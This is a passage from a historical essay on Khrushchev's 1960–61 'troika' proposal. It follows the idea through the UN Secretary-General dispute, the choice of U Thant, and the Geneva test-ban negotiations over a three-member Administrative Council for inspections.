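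Khrushchev wanted to change the system as well as replace Hammarskjöld. He argued that member states could choose someone worthier, but nothing would prevent the next Secretary-General from making the same mistakes.

Later that month he defended the veto in a speech to workers in Moscow. Valerian Zorin, the chief Soviet delegate to the UN, had the text circulated there as a document, *Letter Dated 21 October 1960 from the Permanent Representative* (Zorin, 1960). Khrushchev praised the UN's founders for giving the Soviet Union the same rights in the Security Council as the other great powers when socialist countries were a tiny minority. Even four of the permanent members together could not take a major decision against the fifth. He argued that the UN could work only if the majority did not abuse its position. The troika would have applied that principle to carrying out decisions as well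 as making them.

In the Assembly Khrushchev had also tied the proposal to general and complete disarmament, the abolition of all national armed forces beyond those that each state needed for internal order. Both the Soviet and the Western plans provided for an international force that the UN would use once states had disarmed. Khrushchev said on 23 September that such a force might be useful, but that events in the Congo had made his government wary. On 3 October he asked who would command it. He argued that if the Secretary-General did, the fate of millions would depend on one man's conscience, and that the capitalist, communist and neutral worlds each had their own code of ethics. In the same speech he said that he would accept any Western proposals for international control if the West accepted his disarmament proposals, though this offer evidently did not extend to a single commander.

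### What Khrushchev told Nasser

On 24 September, the day after his first speech, Khrushchev met Gamal Abdel Nasser, the president of the United Arab Republic (the union of Egypt and Syria). The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960) is a translation of the Soviet notes of their talk. Khrushchev was blunter than he had been in public and made several new points, but he was looking for support, so the notes are not reliable evidence of what he privately thought.

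Khrushchev said that the Americans treated the UN as a branch of the State Department, with Hammarskjöld as deputy to the Secretary of State, Christian Herter. He also said that he had nothing against Hammarskjöld personally, who was far from the worst candidate for the post, and that the Soviet government would not object if the Western states chose him as their member of the three. Nine days later he told the Assembly that he had no confidence in Hammarskjöld and called on him to resign. The two statements are hard to reconcile as judgments of Hammarskjöld, but they make more sense if Khrushchev's real target was the office and he attacked its holder to apply pressure.

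Khrushchev told Nasser he feared that the Americans might want to send international forces into the Soviet Union itself. His government would never agree to that, he said, and would rather live under the threat of missiles than of international forces commanded by an American. He also argued that the powers could not settle disarmament until they settled the question of the Secretary-General.

Nasser did not endorse the plan. He replied that a Secretary-General's conduct depended on the powers the Council gave him and on the people who carried out the orders. In the Congo, troops from the United Arab Republic had refused to shoot at Congolese soldiers when the UN command told them to seize the Leopoldville airfield. He thought that most UN personnel there had acted in favour of the West, and that the choice of people was therefore crucial. Unlike Khrushchev's plan, this remedy did not require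 changing the top of the organization. States could instead write a tighter mandate and pick better officers.

Nasser then described his own experience with UN troops, who had come to Egypt after Britain, France and Israel attacked it in 1956. The UN command had refused to let Egyptian aircraft use an airfield in Sinai. Egypt sent a battalion, and the command gave way. Nasser said Lumumba's trouble was that he had no battalion. Khrushchev answered that if representatives of the neutral and socialist states had sat beside Hammarskjöld, they would never have allowed such things. Of Khrushchev's remarks from these weeks, this one shows most clearly that he expected any of the three to be able to hold back the others.

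The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, joked that they still had to convince his Egyptian colleague, Mahmoud Fawzi. Khrushchev said he would gladly vote for a team of Hammarskjöld, Fawzi and Gromyko. Fawzi replied that the Western states would never accept both him and Gromyko, because they knew the two were old friends and allies. The banter raised a serious difficulty, since somebody would have had to decide which states counted as neutral and who could speak for them. If the third member had leaned to one side, the other would have been outnumbered.

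### The answers in the Assembly

Hammarskjöld replied to the call for his resignation on the afternoon of 3 October. In the English text published by a Swedish speech archive as *Svarstal till Nikita Chrusjtjov* (Hammarskjöld, 1960), he regretted that Khrushchev had again made the matter personal. "The man does not count, the institution does," he said. He argued that a chief executive should leave if he weakens the executive and stay if it needs him. He acknowledged that the Soviet Union's statement that it could not work with him might seem a strong reason to resign. But he said resigning would "throw the Organization to the winds", because the Soviet Union had also made clear that it would not elect a successor and would insist on an arrangement that, in his experience, would make an effective executive impossible.

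Khrushchev had given Hammarskjöld this argument by demanding that he leave while refusing to accept a single successor, which meant that his departure would end the office. If the Soviet government had been willing to accept another single Secretary-General, it could have made it much harder for Hammarskjöld to stay.

Hammarskjöld then told the smaller states that the UN was first of all their organization, because they needed its protection and the Soviet Union and the other big powers did not. He said he would remain for the rest of his term as long as those states wished him to. The Assembly gave him an ovation. The speech appealed effectively to the uncommitted states, whose support Khrushchev needed, but it did not answer the charge that one man could not serve three groups. Hammarskjöld addressed that charge at Oxford seven months later.

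Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, had spoken between the two of them, on the morning of 3 October. He agreed with the Soviets that the UN's structure was unbalanced, saying that it had favoured Europe and the Americas from the start and that the admission of so many new states had made the imbalance worse. But he argued that the Congo required frequent and rapid decisions, and that an executive that "is split up and pulls in different directions" could not act adequately or quickly. Nehru wanted the Assembly or the Council to lay down broad policy and the executive to have authority to act within it. He suggested that Hammarskjöld himself consider what organizational steps might help, and he advised against amending the UN Charter then.

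Replacing one Secretary-General with three would have required an amendment to the Charter, which needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States could therefore have blocked the troika even if Khrushchev had won over every uncommitted state.

Nkrumah's position is harder to classify. He spoke just before Khrushchev on 23 September, so he was not responding to the proposal. He was as critical of the Congo operation as any leader outside the Soviet bloc, yet he said it would be "entirely wrong" to blame the Security Council or any senior official for what he called growing pains. He wanted an African command for the UN troops, responsible to the Council, and a committee of African states to supervise aid. He also suggested a permanent African seat on the Council. These changes would have given Africans more influence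 over the operation while keeping a single Secretary-General. Khrushchev told Nasser that Nkrumah's was the best speech so far, though it did not fully reflect the Soviet position.

Khrushchev also claimed support from President Sukarno of Indonesia, who he said had been perfectly right about the UN's outdated structure, and from the delegations of Ghana, Indonesia and the United Arab Republic, among others, which he said had justly criticised the Congo operation. A government could share both complaints without wanting three Secretaries-General. King Hussein of Jordan told the Assembly that the Soviet proposals were thinly concealed efforts to destroy the UN, but he openly sided with the West, so his speech is weak evidence of uncommitted opinion. The following summer, Time's *The Three Horses* reported that surprisingly few neutral governments had accepted the troika. The magazine was unsympathetic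 to Moscow, but Nehru's speech and Nasser's reply support its account.

### Whether an official can be neutral

In April 1961 Khrushchev gave an interview to the American columnist Walter Lippmann. Time reported that they spent eight hours together at Khrushchev's villa on the Black Sea. People remembered the interview for the line "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Hammarskjöld quoted it at the start of his Oxford lecture on 30 May, together with Lippmann's conclusion that Moscow now regarded an impartial international civil servant as a fiction. He added that he did not know whether this summed up the Soviet view accurately. But that view agreed with Khrushchev's remark to the Assembly the previous October that there had never been any saints on earth, and with the demand his negotiators had made at Geneva in March.

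Khrushchev's speeches and the interview add up to an argument in four steps:

- The world's states fall into three groups, with different interests and different ideas of right and wrong.
- An official who carries out a vague mandate has to choose between those interests.
- Whoever he is, he will choose as his own group would.
- Three officials who must agree will therefore serve everyone, while a single one will always serve one group.

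Hammarskjöld accepted that an official with a vague mandate has to make choices. The Council and the Assembly had repeatedly given him texts that expressed "the bare minimum of agreement", he said, and agreement on the words often disappeared once he had to apply them. When the Congolese government split, different groups of member states backed different claimants, so almost anything he did would have offended some of them. He did not think he could avoid the problem by doing nothing, because he was legally bound to carry out any resolution the Council had passed and not withdrawn.

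Khrushchev's argument is weakest where it assumes that three partisans could be fair together when none of them could be fair alone. If nobody can rise above his group, three representatives will agree only when their groups already agree, and the groups disagreed about the Congo. When the three disagreed, the executive would do nothing, which in Leopoldville would have favoured whoever had the most soldiers.

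Hammarskjöld first appealed to law and history. The earliest plan for the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had provided for nine national secretaries, each with a national staff, but the League's first Secretary-General, Eric Drummond, built an international staff. Article 100 of the UN Charter went further by forbidding the staff to take instructions from any government. The Soviet Union was one of the four powers that proposed the article. At San Francisco in 1945, the drafters also rejected a plan for governments to choose deputies in the same way as the Secretary-General, because the deputies would then answer to the bodies that elected them. The drafters had thus considered and refused a cabinet of officials sharing political responsibility fifteen years before Khrushchev made his proposal.

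All this established that the troika was contrary to the Charter, but it could not show that the Charter was right, which mattered because Khrushchev was asking to change it.

In the more important part of the lecture, Hammarskjöld distinguished two meanings of neutrality. The first is never taking a position on a political question. The League's Secretariat had worked this way, but he thought the Charter no longer allowed it, because Article 98 lets the Council and the Assembly give the Secretary-General political tasks. The second is acting without being influenced by any national interest or ideology, which Hammarskjöld recognised as an official's duty.

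Hammarskjöld believed that an international official could act neutrally. The Charter, international law and earlier resolutions would guide him in many cases. Where they did not, he could consult governments privately, as Hammarskjöld did through their missions in New York, or use advisory committees like the one Hammarskjöld had set up for the Congo, whose members represented different political positions. The official would still have to use some personal judgment, and he must then be aware of his own sympathies and keep them from affecting his actions, as any judge must. At a press conference two weeks later, Hammarskjöld said, in words close to Khrushchev's own, that there was no neutral man, but there was "neutral action by the right kind of man".

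One can accept nearly all of this and still side with Moscow in practice. The weakest premise is that other people can tell when an official has acted neutrally. Hammarskjöld wrote that an official who knows himself to be free of personal influences has done his duty, and that a conflict with one interest or another may then be a sign of his neutrality. But only the official can know whether he is free of those influences. His clear conscience is no evidence to a government that thinks he is biased, and if complaints can count as proof of neutrality, that government cannot show that he is wrong. The comparison with a judge is also incomplete, because a losing party can usually appeal, while a government that objected to Hammarskjöld's reading of a mandate had to find a majority to change it.

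Hammarskjöld knew that the Soviet Union was not alone in its doubts. He recalled that in 1952 and 1953 American authorities had publicly investigated the loyalty of Americans on the UN staff, relying mostly on inference. The organization had refused to dismiss people on a government's suspicion alone. He also warned against filling the Secretariat with officials on short loan from their governments, who would have to think of their careers at home, and said they should make up no more than about a third of the staff.

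### The choice of U Thant

Hammarskjöld died on 18 September 1961, when his aircraft crashed near Ndola in Northern Rhodesia on the way to talks with Tshombe. The Charter has no rule for replacing a Secretary-General who dies in office. His death gave Moscow leverage it had lacked a year earlier, because it could now veto any successor in the Security Council, even though the Americans could still block a Charter amendment.

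The Soviet Union first proposed to promote three of the UN's under-secretaries: Georgi Arkadev of the Soviet Union, Ralph Bunche of the United States and Chakravarthi Narasimhan of India. President Kennedy objected that a troika has three horses but only one driver. To avoid the Soviet veto, the United States and Britain argued that the Assembly could appoint an interim head alone. Papers Past's *East-West Deadlock On U.N. Secretariat Issue*, a news report from early October, describes how this dispute held up the smaller states' search for a compromise. Mongi Slim of Tunisia, the Assembly's president and the candidate the United States favoured, undid the plan by insisting that the Council consider the candidates first.

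Zorin and the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, began negotiating directly on 29 September. Within about a week Moscow had agreed to a single acting Secretary-General and Washington had dropped Slim for U Thant of Burma. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1961) described Thant as 52 years old and his country's representative at the UN since 1957. On 7 October, Papers Past's *Stalemate on U.N. Post* quoted a Soviet bloc source who called agreement "very near". Agreement took almost four more weeks, because the two governments disagreed about how many assistants Thant should have and whether he would have to listen to them.

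| Time | Soviet position | American position |
|---|---|---|
| Late September | Three heads, one from each group of states | One interim head, whom the Assembly would appoint without the Council |
| Early October | One acting Secretary-General, with three assistants whom he must consult | One Secretary-General, with five assistants whom he may consult |
| Later in October | Four assistants: an American, a Soviet citizen, an African and a Latin American | Five assistants, including a Western European |
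| Late October | Six or seven assistants, including an Eastern European | Still five |
| 1 to 3 November | Thant decides the number | Thant decides the number |

The number of assistants mattered because of who would fill the posts. Three assistants with a right to be consulted would have reproduced the troika just below the Secretary-General. Moscow also wanted Thant to declare in advance that he would act "in agreement" with his under-secretaries, a promise that, if strictly kept, would have given each of them a veto. A fifth assistant from Western Europe would have given the Western alliance two places to the Soviet bloc's one, and adding an Eastern European would have restored parity. The same governments had settled a very similar dispute over the Administrator's deputies at Geneva in July 1960.

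Hammarskjöld had supported a plan for five assistants: one American, one Soviet citizen and three people from countries outside any power bloc. The CIA noted that this wording seemed to accept the division of the world into three blocs, but Hammarskjöld assured the American delegation on 20 July that it set no new standard for choosing staff. He intended to keep the right to appoint the assistants himself. African and Asian members promoted the plan, which was not an American invention, as an alternative to the troika. It followed Nehru's advice fairly closely, since it adapted the Secretariat without amending the Charter or dividing authority over final decisions.

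By late October the Western governments disagreed among themselves. London told its ambassador to accept seven assistants and refuse four, and he persuaded Stevenson to take seven as a last resort, but the State Department would accept only five. On 1 November Stevenson suggested leaving the choice to Thant, who prepared a statement that named no figure. The Council recommended Thant unanimously in a private meeting on 3 November, and Zorin, its president that month, signed the letter reporting the decision (United Nations, 1961). The Assembly appointed Thant the same day by 103 votes to none. A sponsor of the resolution called it "a very happy solution" after several weeks of consultation (United Nations, 1961). Thant was to serve as acting Secretary-General until 10 April 1963, when Hammarskjöld's term would have ended.

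Moscow had gained a Secretary-General from an uncommitted Asian country whom it had helped to choose. It had also kept its veto over the selection, even for a temporary post, by preventing the Assembly from making the appointment alone. But it had dropped its demands for three heads, compulsory consultation and a fixed number of assistants, and Thant would make decisions alone, as Hammarskjöld had. American officials were satisfied. In *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs*, a review of the Assembly session written that December, Cleveland (1961) treated the new Secretary-General as progress towards Washington's aim of strengthening the UN executive.

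The Soviet government worked with Thant without formally withdrawing the demand. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 he appealed to Kennedy and Khrushchev for restraint, and according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev wrote on 25 October to welcome his initiative. When the Council met on 30 November to recommend Thant for a full appointment, Zorin said that his country would keep striving for a Secretariat with three heads, the only arrangement "consonant with reality", but he supported Thant. The State Department's *Airgram From the Mission to the United Nations* records that he did so because, in his view, Thant had done well in the Caribbean crisis and had shown that he could take the legitimate interests of the main groups of states into account, which Khrushchev had told the Assembly two years earlier no one man could do.

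When Bunche's post fell vacant in 1971, some people at the UN expected the Soviet Union to revive the dispute. Thant told the American ambassador, George Bush, that he rejected any suggestion that a Secretary-General should clear his decisions with a Soviet and an American under-secretary. Bush's report of the conversation is in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume V*.

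## Geneva and Vienna, 1961: three administrators who must agree

The Soviet delegation brought the troika to Geneva six months after Khrushchev's first speech about it, while Hammarskjöld was still in office. When the test-ban conference resumed on 21 March 1961, the United States had a new president, John F. Kennedy, and a new negotiator, Arthur Dean, who arrived with a list of concessions. Tsarapkin spoke before Dean or Ormsby-Gore could present them. He attacked the idea of a single executive at the head of any international organization, often citing the Congo, and withdrew his government's agreement to a single Administrator. He also complained that France, an ally of the two Western powers, was still testing.

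### The Administrative Council

Tsarapkin wanted to replace the Administrator with an Administrative Council of three members, one representing the Soviet Union and its allies, one the United States, Britain and their allies, and one the uncommitted states. The three groups would be "equally represented and invested with equal rights". The Council would "act as a single whole", and its members would "agree amongst themselves on all steps" in carrying out their duties. Tsarapkin later said that this made deputy administrators unnecessary, so the five posts that the three powers had agreed on the previous July would disappear.

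Tsarapkin said very little more about how the Council would work. Western delegates asked whether its three members would vote and whether their decisions would have to be unanimous. He answered that the members would "act in agreement", and he added nothing to that in later sessions.

As a rule for taking decisions, the phrase can only mean unanimity, because a Council that acts by two votes to one has not agreed. Read more loosely, it could mean just that three sensible people ought to find common ground, which is roughly what Khrushchev had told the General Assembly. The words "all steps" went further than Tsarapkin's veto list of January 1959, because they made no exception for routine business. Taken literally, they required the three to agree on a shipment of spare parts as well as on an inspection.

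### The Western draft treaty

Kennedy had told his aides that he wanted a determined effort to get a treaty. He had also replaced the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, with Glenn Seaborg, and the agency then dropped some of its objections to a softer American position. Dean explained the new terms in a series of speeches from 21 March. On 18 April the two Western delegations presented a complete draft treaty at the conference's 292nd meeting, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 3 June 1961 from the Permanent Representatives* (1961). The UN's Russian translation of that letter, Dean and Stevenson (1961), *Письмо постоянных представителей Соединенного Королевства Великобритании и Северной Ирландии и Соединенных Штатов*, contains the full text. (The Dean who signed it was Sir Patrick Dean, Britain's representative at the UN.)

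The largest concession was on the Commission's seats, which the draft increased from seven to eleven. Two Western allies, three Soviet allies and three uncommitted states would sit beside the Original Parties, a division of 4-4-3. With all eleven voting, an ordinary decision would need six votes, so each bloc would have to win over two of the three uncommitted states. The West would lose the advantage it had under its earlier 3-2-2 plan. A footnote made the offer conditional on agreement on a reliable, rapid and effective control system and all the other articles. Tsarapkin accepted the total and the division on 7 April, before the Western delegations had presented the full draft. He accepted none of the other new proposals.

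Several of those proposals also moved towards parity:

- **Budget.** The total and the scale of contributions would need the consent of all three Original Parties. This gave Moscow most of the financial veto it had wanted since 1959.
- **Staff.** The Administrator would have to recruit equal numbers from the two alliances, both at headquarters and at each control post.
- **Deputies.** He would appoint two of his five deputies on the recommendation, or with the approval, of the Soviet government, and two others on the same terms for the United States and Britain.
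- **Heads of control posts.** An American or a Briton would run each post in the Soviet Union, and a Soviet citizen would run each post in the United States and Britain.

The disputes over budget and staff were familiar, and narrower than before. Tsarapkin still wanted a veto over each section of the budget and a fixed national division of the last third of the staff. He also demanded equal contributions from all three Original Parties, so the two Western powers together would have paid twice the Soviet share.

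Parity on the Commission was of limited use to Moscow, however, because under the draft the Commission would not vote on inspections in the territory of an Original Party. Even if the Soviet Union had held every Eastern seat and won over all three uncommitted members, it would have had no lawful means of stopping a team on its way to Siberia. That power would have belonged to the Administrator, a single official whose post could not be divided equally between the two sides. Moscow would have had two deputies near him and a say in choosing him, but he could have acted without anyone's consent.

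### An unidentified tremor under the Western draft

Suppose control posts record a weak tremor in Soviet Central Asia that could be either an earthquake or an explosion. They send their readings to the data analysis centre in Vienna, which must first locate the tremor. To do this, it needs at least four clear arrival times that agree to within three seconds, including those of the first waves at three different posts.

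The centre then has to establish the tremor's strength, because the draft exempted underground events below magnitude 4.75 from both the ban and inspection. It defined magnitude as

M = Q + log₁₀(A / GT)

Here A is half the largest swing on the seismograph's record during the first five cycles, measured in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). G is the instrument's magnification, T is the period of the wave in seconds, and Q is a correction for distance taken from a table in the draft. At a post about 3,700 kilometres away, Q is 6.7. For a wave with a period of one second, ground movement of about 0.011 microns at that post gives a magnitude of 4.75, while 0.010 microns gives 4.70. The tremor qualifies only if at least half of the posts that can measure it at suitable distances get 4.75 or more, so in a borderline case a tiny difference in how a few records are read could decide whether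 anyone may inspect.

A tremor above the threshold is open to inspection unless it started more than 60 kilometres down, started under the deep ocean without a matching sound signal in the water, or was a foreshock or aftershock of a strong earthquake that the posts had clearly identified. If the tremor qualifies, the Administrator announces this at headquarters. He publishes the time, the place, the area to be searched and the evidence, if possible within 72 hours of the tremor.

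The United States or Britain has 15 days from the release of the data to request an inspection. If the Soviet Union's quota for the year (20 in the April draft) is not used up, the Administrator must send a team at once. For a country that is not an Original Party, the Commission decides within 48 hours of a request, and neither that country nor the members of its alliance take part in the decision.

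All the scientists and technicians on the team would be American or British, and Soviet observers could accompany them. The Soviet government would agree to admit the team immediately and unconditionally, provide transport and not interfere. Besides searching and drilling, the inspectors could question local people and fly low over the area. They would stay until the Administrator recalled them. They would send their reports to him, with copies to the Soviet government, and he would have 24 hours to pass them to the Commission and every party to the treaty.

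Nobody in this sequence has the right to stop a valid inspection. The weak point is the Administrator, who could misread the evidence or lose his nerve. The Western governments relied on exact criteria and short deadlines to make both unlikely.

### The same tremor with three administrators

Tsarapkin did not rewrite the inspection procedure to fit his Council. The table therefore replaces the Administrator in the April draft with the Council and uses the literal meaning of "all steps."

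| Step | Who acts under the April draft | Could one of three administrators stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing and equipping the posts | The Administrator, under rules the Commission approves | Yes, by refusing an appointment or a repair. |
| Recording the tremor and reporting it | Staff at the posts | No, if the post is working. |
| Locating and measuring it | The data analysis centre | Not directly, but he could dispute the result at the next step. |
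| Declaring that it qualifies and publishing the area and data | The Administrator | Yes. |
| Requesting an inspection | The United States or Britain | No, but without a declared area the request has nothing to refer to. |
| Sending the team | The Administrator, who has no choice if the request is valid | Yes, unless the treaty also left the Council no choice. |
| Admitting the team | The Soviet government | No. The Council has no part in this. |
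| Supplying the team during the search | The Administrator's staff | Yes, by refusing more people or equipment. |
| Recalling the team | The Administrator | Yes. All three would have to agree to end the search. |
| Circulating the report | The Administrator | Yes, although the Soviet government would already have its copy. |

Unanimity would not always have favoured the inspected side. A Soviet administrator could not have recalled a team on his own once it was at work. The rule on exclusions would also have worked against him on paper, because a tremor stayed open to inspection unless it clearly met one of the four tests. If he insisted that it had started 65 kilometres down and his Western colleague said 55, the three would not have agreed to exclude it. But declaring the tremor eligible for inspection also required his agreement, so he could have prevented the inspection by withholding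 it.

Delaying an inspection would have been nearly as useful to him as refusing it. Inspectors were to bring portable seismographs to record aftershocks, which die away, and a delay would also have given a government that had tested in secret more time to clear the site. The draft's 72-hour limit was meant for an official who could decide alone, and Tsarapkin's formula had no way to break a deadlock.

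"A veto over inspections" is therefore a fair description of the proposal's effect, though not of its wording. Khrushchev's 1959 quota scheme had let each side inspect a fixed number of times without a vote, so one could argue that the Council would have had to honour a request within the quota. That reading would remove the veto over dispatching inspectors but leave the veto over the earlier declaration, unless the treaty also took that decision away from the Council, which Tsarapkin never said it would.

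The description is also too narrow, because the consent requirement covered all the executive's work, including appointments, equipment and the release of data, and any of the three members could withhold consent. An American administrator could have kept Soviet inspectors out of Nevada, and an official from an uncommitted state could have stopped an inspection that both rivals wanted. Although the members had equal legal rights, a rule that made every inspection easy to stop hurt the West more, because Western governments cared much more about getting inspectors into the Soviet Union than Moscow did about sending its own to the United States.

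### The sliding quota of 29 May

Dean kept making offers. On 29 May he replaced the fixed figure of 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union with a sliding scale. If the system located no more than 60 tremors of magnitude 4.75 or above in a year, the quota would be 12. Every five tremors above 60 would add one inspection, up to a total of 20.

| Located tremors in the year | Inspections allowed | Share of tremors |
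|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 60 | 12 | 20% |
| 80 | 16 | 20% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 150 | 20 | 13% |

For 60 to 100 tremors, the range American estimates then suggested, the scale gave the West one inspection for every five events. The April draft had already set 20 percent of the yearly average as one of the minimums below which the Commission could not reduce the quota in later reviews. Dean's new offer kept the American principle of inspecting a fixed share and lowered the number only for quiet years. Soviet negotiators ignored the offer. The American government had found it difficult to agree on even this position.

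The dispute over the Council also reduced the value of any number of inspections the two sides might have agreed on. Twenty inspections that a Soviet official could hold up might have been less useful to the West than three that went ahead automatically. Yet the Soviet Union offered only three a year and also demanded a share in running them.

### The Western objections

The American government had settled on its interpretation of the proposal by 22 April, when the National Security Council discussed a paper by John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. The State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation* gives the text. McCloy wrote that the proposed control council could not act unless all three members agreed, which he called "a nullification of the concept of an independent inspection or verification system". He argued that if Washington accepted this for a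 test ban, it would have to expect the same arrangement in any general disarmament treaty and would be laying the foundation for a serious attack on the United Nations.

McCloy mainly discussed whether to resume American tests. He expected the Soviet delegation to drag the talks out until it could merge them with the general disarmament negotiations planned for 31 July, while an unpoliced moratorium continued to bind the United States. One of his arguments against testing was that it would relieve the pressure Moscow might otherwise face over its demand for three administrators. He evidently thought the Soviet Union was losing support because of the proposal. The National Security Council agreed to recall Dean for discussions and to prepare international opinion for "a possible show-down".

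In London, the Foreign Office minister Joseph Godber told the Labour MP Arthur Henderson in a written answer on 15 May that each of the three administrators would have a veto, and that Britain would not accept the arrangement even if they decided by majority (Hansard, 1961). On 31 July another Labour MP, Frank Allaun, suggested that any two of the three parties might exercise control. Godber answered that even this was incompatible with "speedy and effective administration", and that impartial servants of an international organization should carry out the treaty, not representatives of divergent national or political interests (Hansard, 1961).

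The refusal is hard to justify by the danger of a veto, because majority voting would have removed that danger. Whenever the Soviet and Western administrators disagreed, the one from an uncommitted state would have decided. All three powers had expected a single Administrator to come from an uncommitted state too, so much the same sort of person would have made the final decision in a contested case under either plan. Voting would not have slowed decisions much either, since three people in one building can vote well within 72 hours.

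Godber's point about impartial servants was stronger. The April draft left the Administrator no choice about a valid request and forbade him to take instructions from any government. Three representatives with votes would probably have treated each request as an open question. A government in Cairo or Delhi unwilling to offend Moscow could have told its representative to vote against, and two votes would then have blocked an inspection that the West was entitled to under the treaty. An Administrator from the same country might have felt the same pressure, but he would have had to break the rules to give in to it.

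The other good reason for refusing was that the Western governments could hardly accept three representatives in Vienna and then tell the UN General Assembly that the same arrangement was wrong in principle.

Still, they could have tested Tsarapkin by offering to discuss a Council that decided by majority. Months of questioning had failed to get a voting rule out of him, but this offer would have made him consider giving up the veto or defend it openly. The risk was that he would accept the principle of three representatives and keep arguing about how they should vote. Godber's answers show that London was unwilling to take that risk, although Moscow had given no sign that it would accept majority voting.

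### Vienna, 3 and 4 June 1961

Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna hoping for some flexibility. TIME reported that Khrushchev called the troika "a basic Soviet position and not negotiable". The magazine also quoted Tsarapkin as saying in Geneva that his government was "never again going to be caught with a neutral". A State Department list of documents shows that Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, and Gromyko discussed the proposal in a separate conversation on 3 June.

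The two leaders turned to nuclear testing on Sunday 4 June. According to Kennedy's own account in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Khrushchev insisted on the troika because he believed no one was neutral, and he said that in these circumstances control was a form of espionage. He argued that there could be no serious inspection until the powers had accepted general and complete disarmament, so he wanted to merge the two negotiations. Kennedy thought a merger would be wrong. He tried to interest Khrushchev in the danger that more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but Khrushchev answered that a test ban alone would not matter much. Kennedy concluded that Moscow had lost interest in a ban. Khrushchev did promise that the Soviet Union would not resume testing until the United States did, and Gromyko told Rusk the same.

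Khrushchev also handed Kennedy an aide-mémoire, a written summary of the Soviet position. In it, the Soviet Union again asked for a three-man council and for underground tests to be left out of the main treaty until the powers agreed on them separately. But it would accept all Western proposals on a test ban "without reserve" if the West accepted general and complete disarmament, according to *Meeting On Germany Sought By Russia*, a news report from that June. "Let us solve both problems together," the aide-mémoire read. Since the Western proposals included a single Administrator, the offer implied that Moscow would drop the troika. Later questions at Geneva and an exchange of diplomatic notes confirmed that the West could have the controls it wanted only as part of general and complete disarmament.

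The offer had a certain logic, since a state without armed forces has few military secrets and foreign inspectors would threaten it less. But it required the West to negotiate the abolition of armies before it could get a reliable inspectorate for one kind of weapons test. The two sides had also swapped positions since 1958, when the West tied a test ban to wider disarmament.

The offer is also hard to reconcile with what Khrushchev had told Nasser in September 1960. He had then made three executives a condition of disarmament, but in Vienna he treated disarmament as a reason to do without them. The two positions are partly compatible if inspectors are considered separately from soldiers, since in 1960 he had been worried about an international army. But a disarmed Soviet Union would have faced both inspectors and an international army, and the aide-mémoire's promise concerned only the test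 ban.

The exchange soon became public. According to the State Department's *Soviet Union* volume, Rusk gave copies of the aide-mémoire to the NATO allies on 5 June and told them that the Vienna talks had produced no surprises. Pravda published the Soviet text on 11 June in *O pamiatnykh zapiskakh, vruchennykh N.S. Khrushchevym Presidentu SShA Kennedy* (1961). On 17 June, Washington delivered its own aide-mémoire on the Geneva talks, which it then circulated through the United Nations in the *Letter dated 21 Jun 1961 from the Deputy Permanent Representative* (1961).

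Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, had meanwhile suggested avoiding the dispute. His *Memorandum From the Ambassador to the Soviet Union (Thompson)* urged Rusk to declare at Geneva that the United States could accept neither the troika nor an endless moratorium without controls. The United States should then propose a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under the sea, with the absolute minimum of control posts. Thompson thought one on the Chinese border and one other would be enough, and saw only a "slight possibility" that Moscow would agree. An organization with two posts would have needed few staff, and who directed it would have mattered much less.

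### The offers of August

American pressure to resume testing grew during the summer. In July a Gallup poll found Americans in favour by more than two to one. On 23 August the State Department declared that Soviet rejection of the April draft would "invite resumption of nuclear tests", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Stalemate*. Kennedy nevertheless sent Dean back with more concessions. On 28 August Dean offered to drop the 4.75 threshold, and so ban all underground tests, if the Soviet Union would accept more control posts or more inspections.

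Two days later he proposed that any seven of the Commission's eleven members could dismiss the Administrator, and that no Original Party could veto the dismissal. Under the 4-4-3 division, the Soviet Union and its three allies would have had exactly enough votes if all three uncommitted members joined them, and so would the West. If one alliance wanted to remove an Administrator, the other could have kept him in office with the support of a single uncommitted state.

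This partly answered the Soviet complaint about Hammarskjöld. The power to dismiss would also have been stronger than it looked, because all three Original Parties would have had to agree on the next Administrator. Moscow could have helped to remove one man and then refused every successor, leaving the first deputy in charge. The threat of dismissal might have made an Administrator careful, but dismissing him could not have stopped an inspection he had already ordered, whereas under the Soviet proposal such an inspection could have been blocked.

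On 30 August Dean also offered to let half of each inspection team sent to the Soviet Union come from uncommitted states. The other half and the leader would still be American or British. Moscow would have had fewer Western visitors to watch, but it still could not have placed its own citizens on the team.

The conference never discussed either offer. Before the delegates could meet again, Moscow radio announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing. The statement cited French tests and the tension over Germany and Berlin, and belittled the value of a test ban on its own. The first explosion followed on 1 September. The United States had not tested, so Khrushchev had broken his promise to Kennedy within three months.

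### How the inspectorate disappeared

Kennedy and Macmillan replied on 3 September by proposing an immediate ban on atmospheric tests that produced fallout, with each country using its own instruments to monitor compliance. The Western powers had never agreed to ban tests in any environment without some international control machinery. The British and American officials who drafted the offer in Rusk's office mainly wanted to embarrass Moscow and did not expect it to accept, though they were prepared to carry out the ban. Khrushchev rejected the offer on 9 September, and the United States resumed underground testing on 15 September.

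That autumn the West won a General Assembly vote, 71 to 11 with 15 abstentions, for a resolution calling for a test-ban treaty under effective international control. The Geneva conference reconvened on 28 November, and Tsarapkin presented a new draft without international control. It would ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, and each state would rely on its own detection system. A moratorium would cover underground tests until the powers agreed on how to police them as part of general and complete disarmament. TIME's *Foreign Relations Ho Hum* described a text of four paragraphs and quoted Tsarapkin's remark that "quite another approach" was now necessary. To show that national systems were good enough, the Soviet government cited the Kennedy–Macmillan offer. Dean replied that the offer had covered only the atmosphere and had expired on 9 September. He was right,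 but the offer had still weakened the Western case for international monitoring above ground.

The Soviet Union had no use for an Administrative Council without an inspectorate for it to run. The West had not accepted the demand for three administrators, which Moscow still maintained. The conference ended in January 1962 after 353 meetings, without agreement even on a final communiqué.

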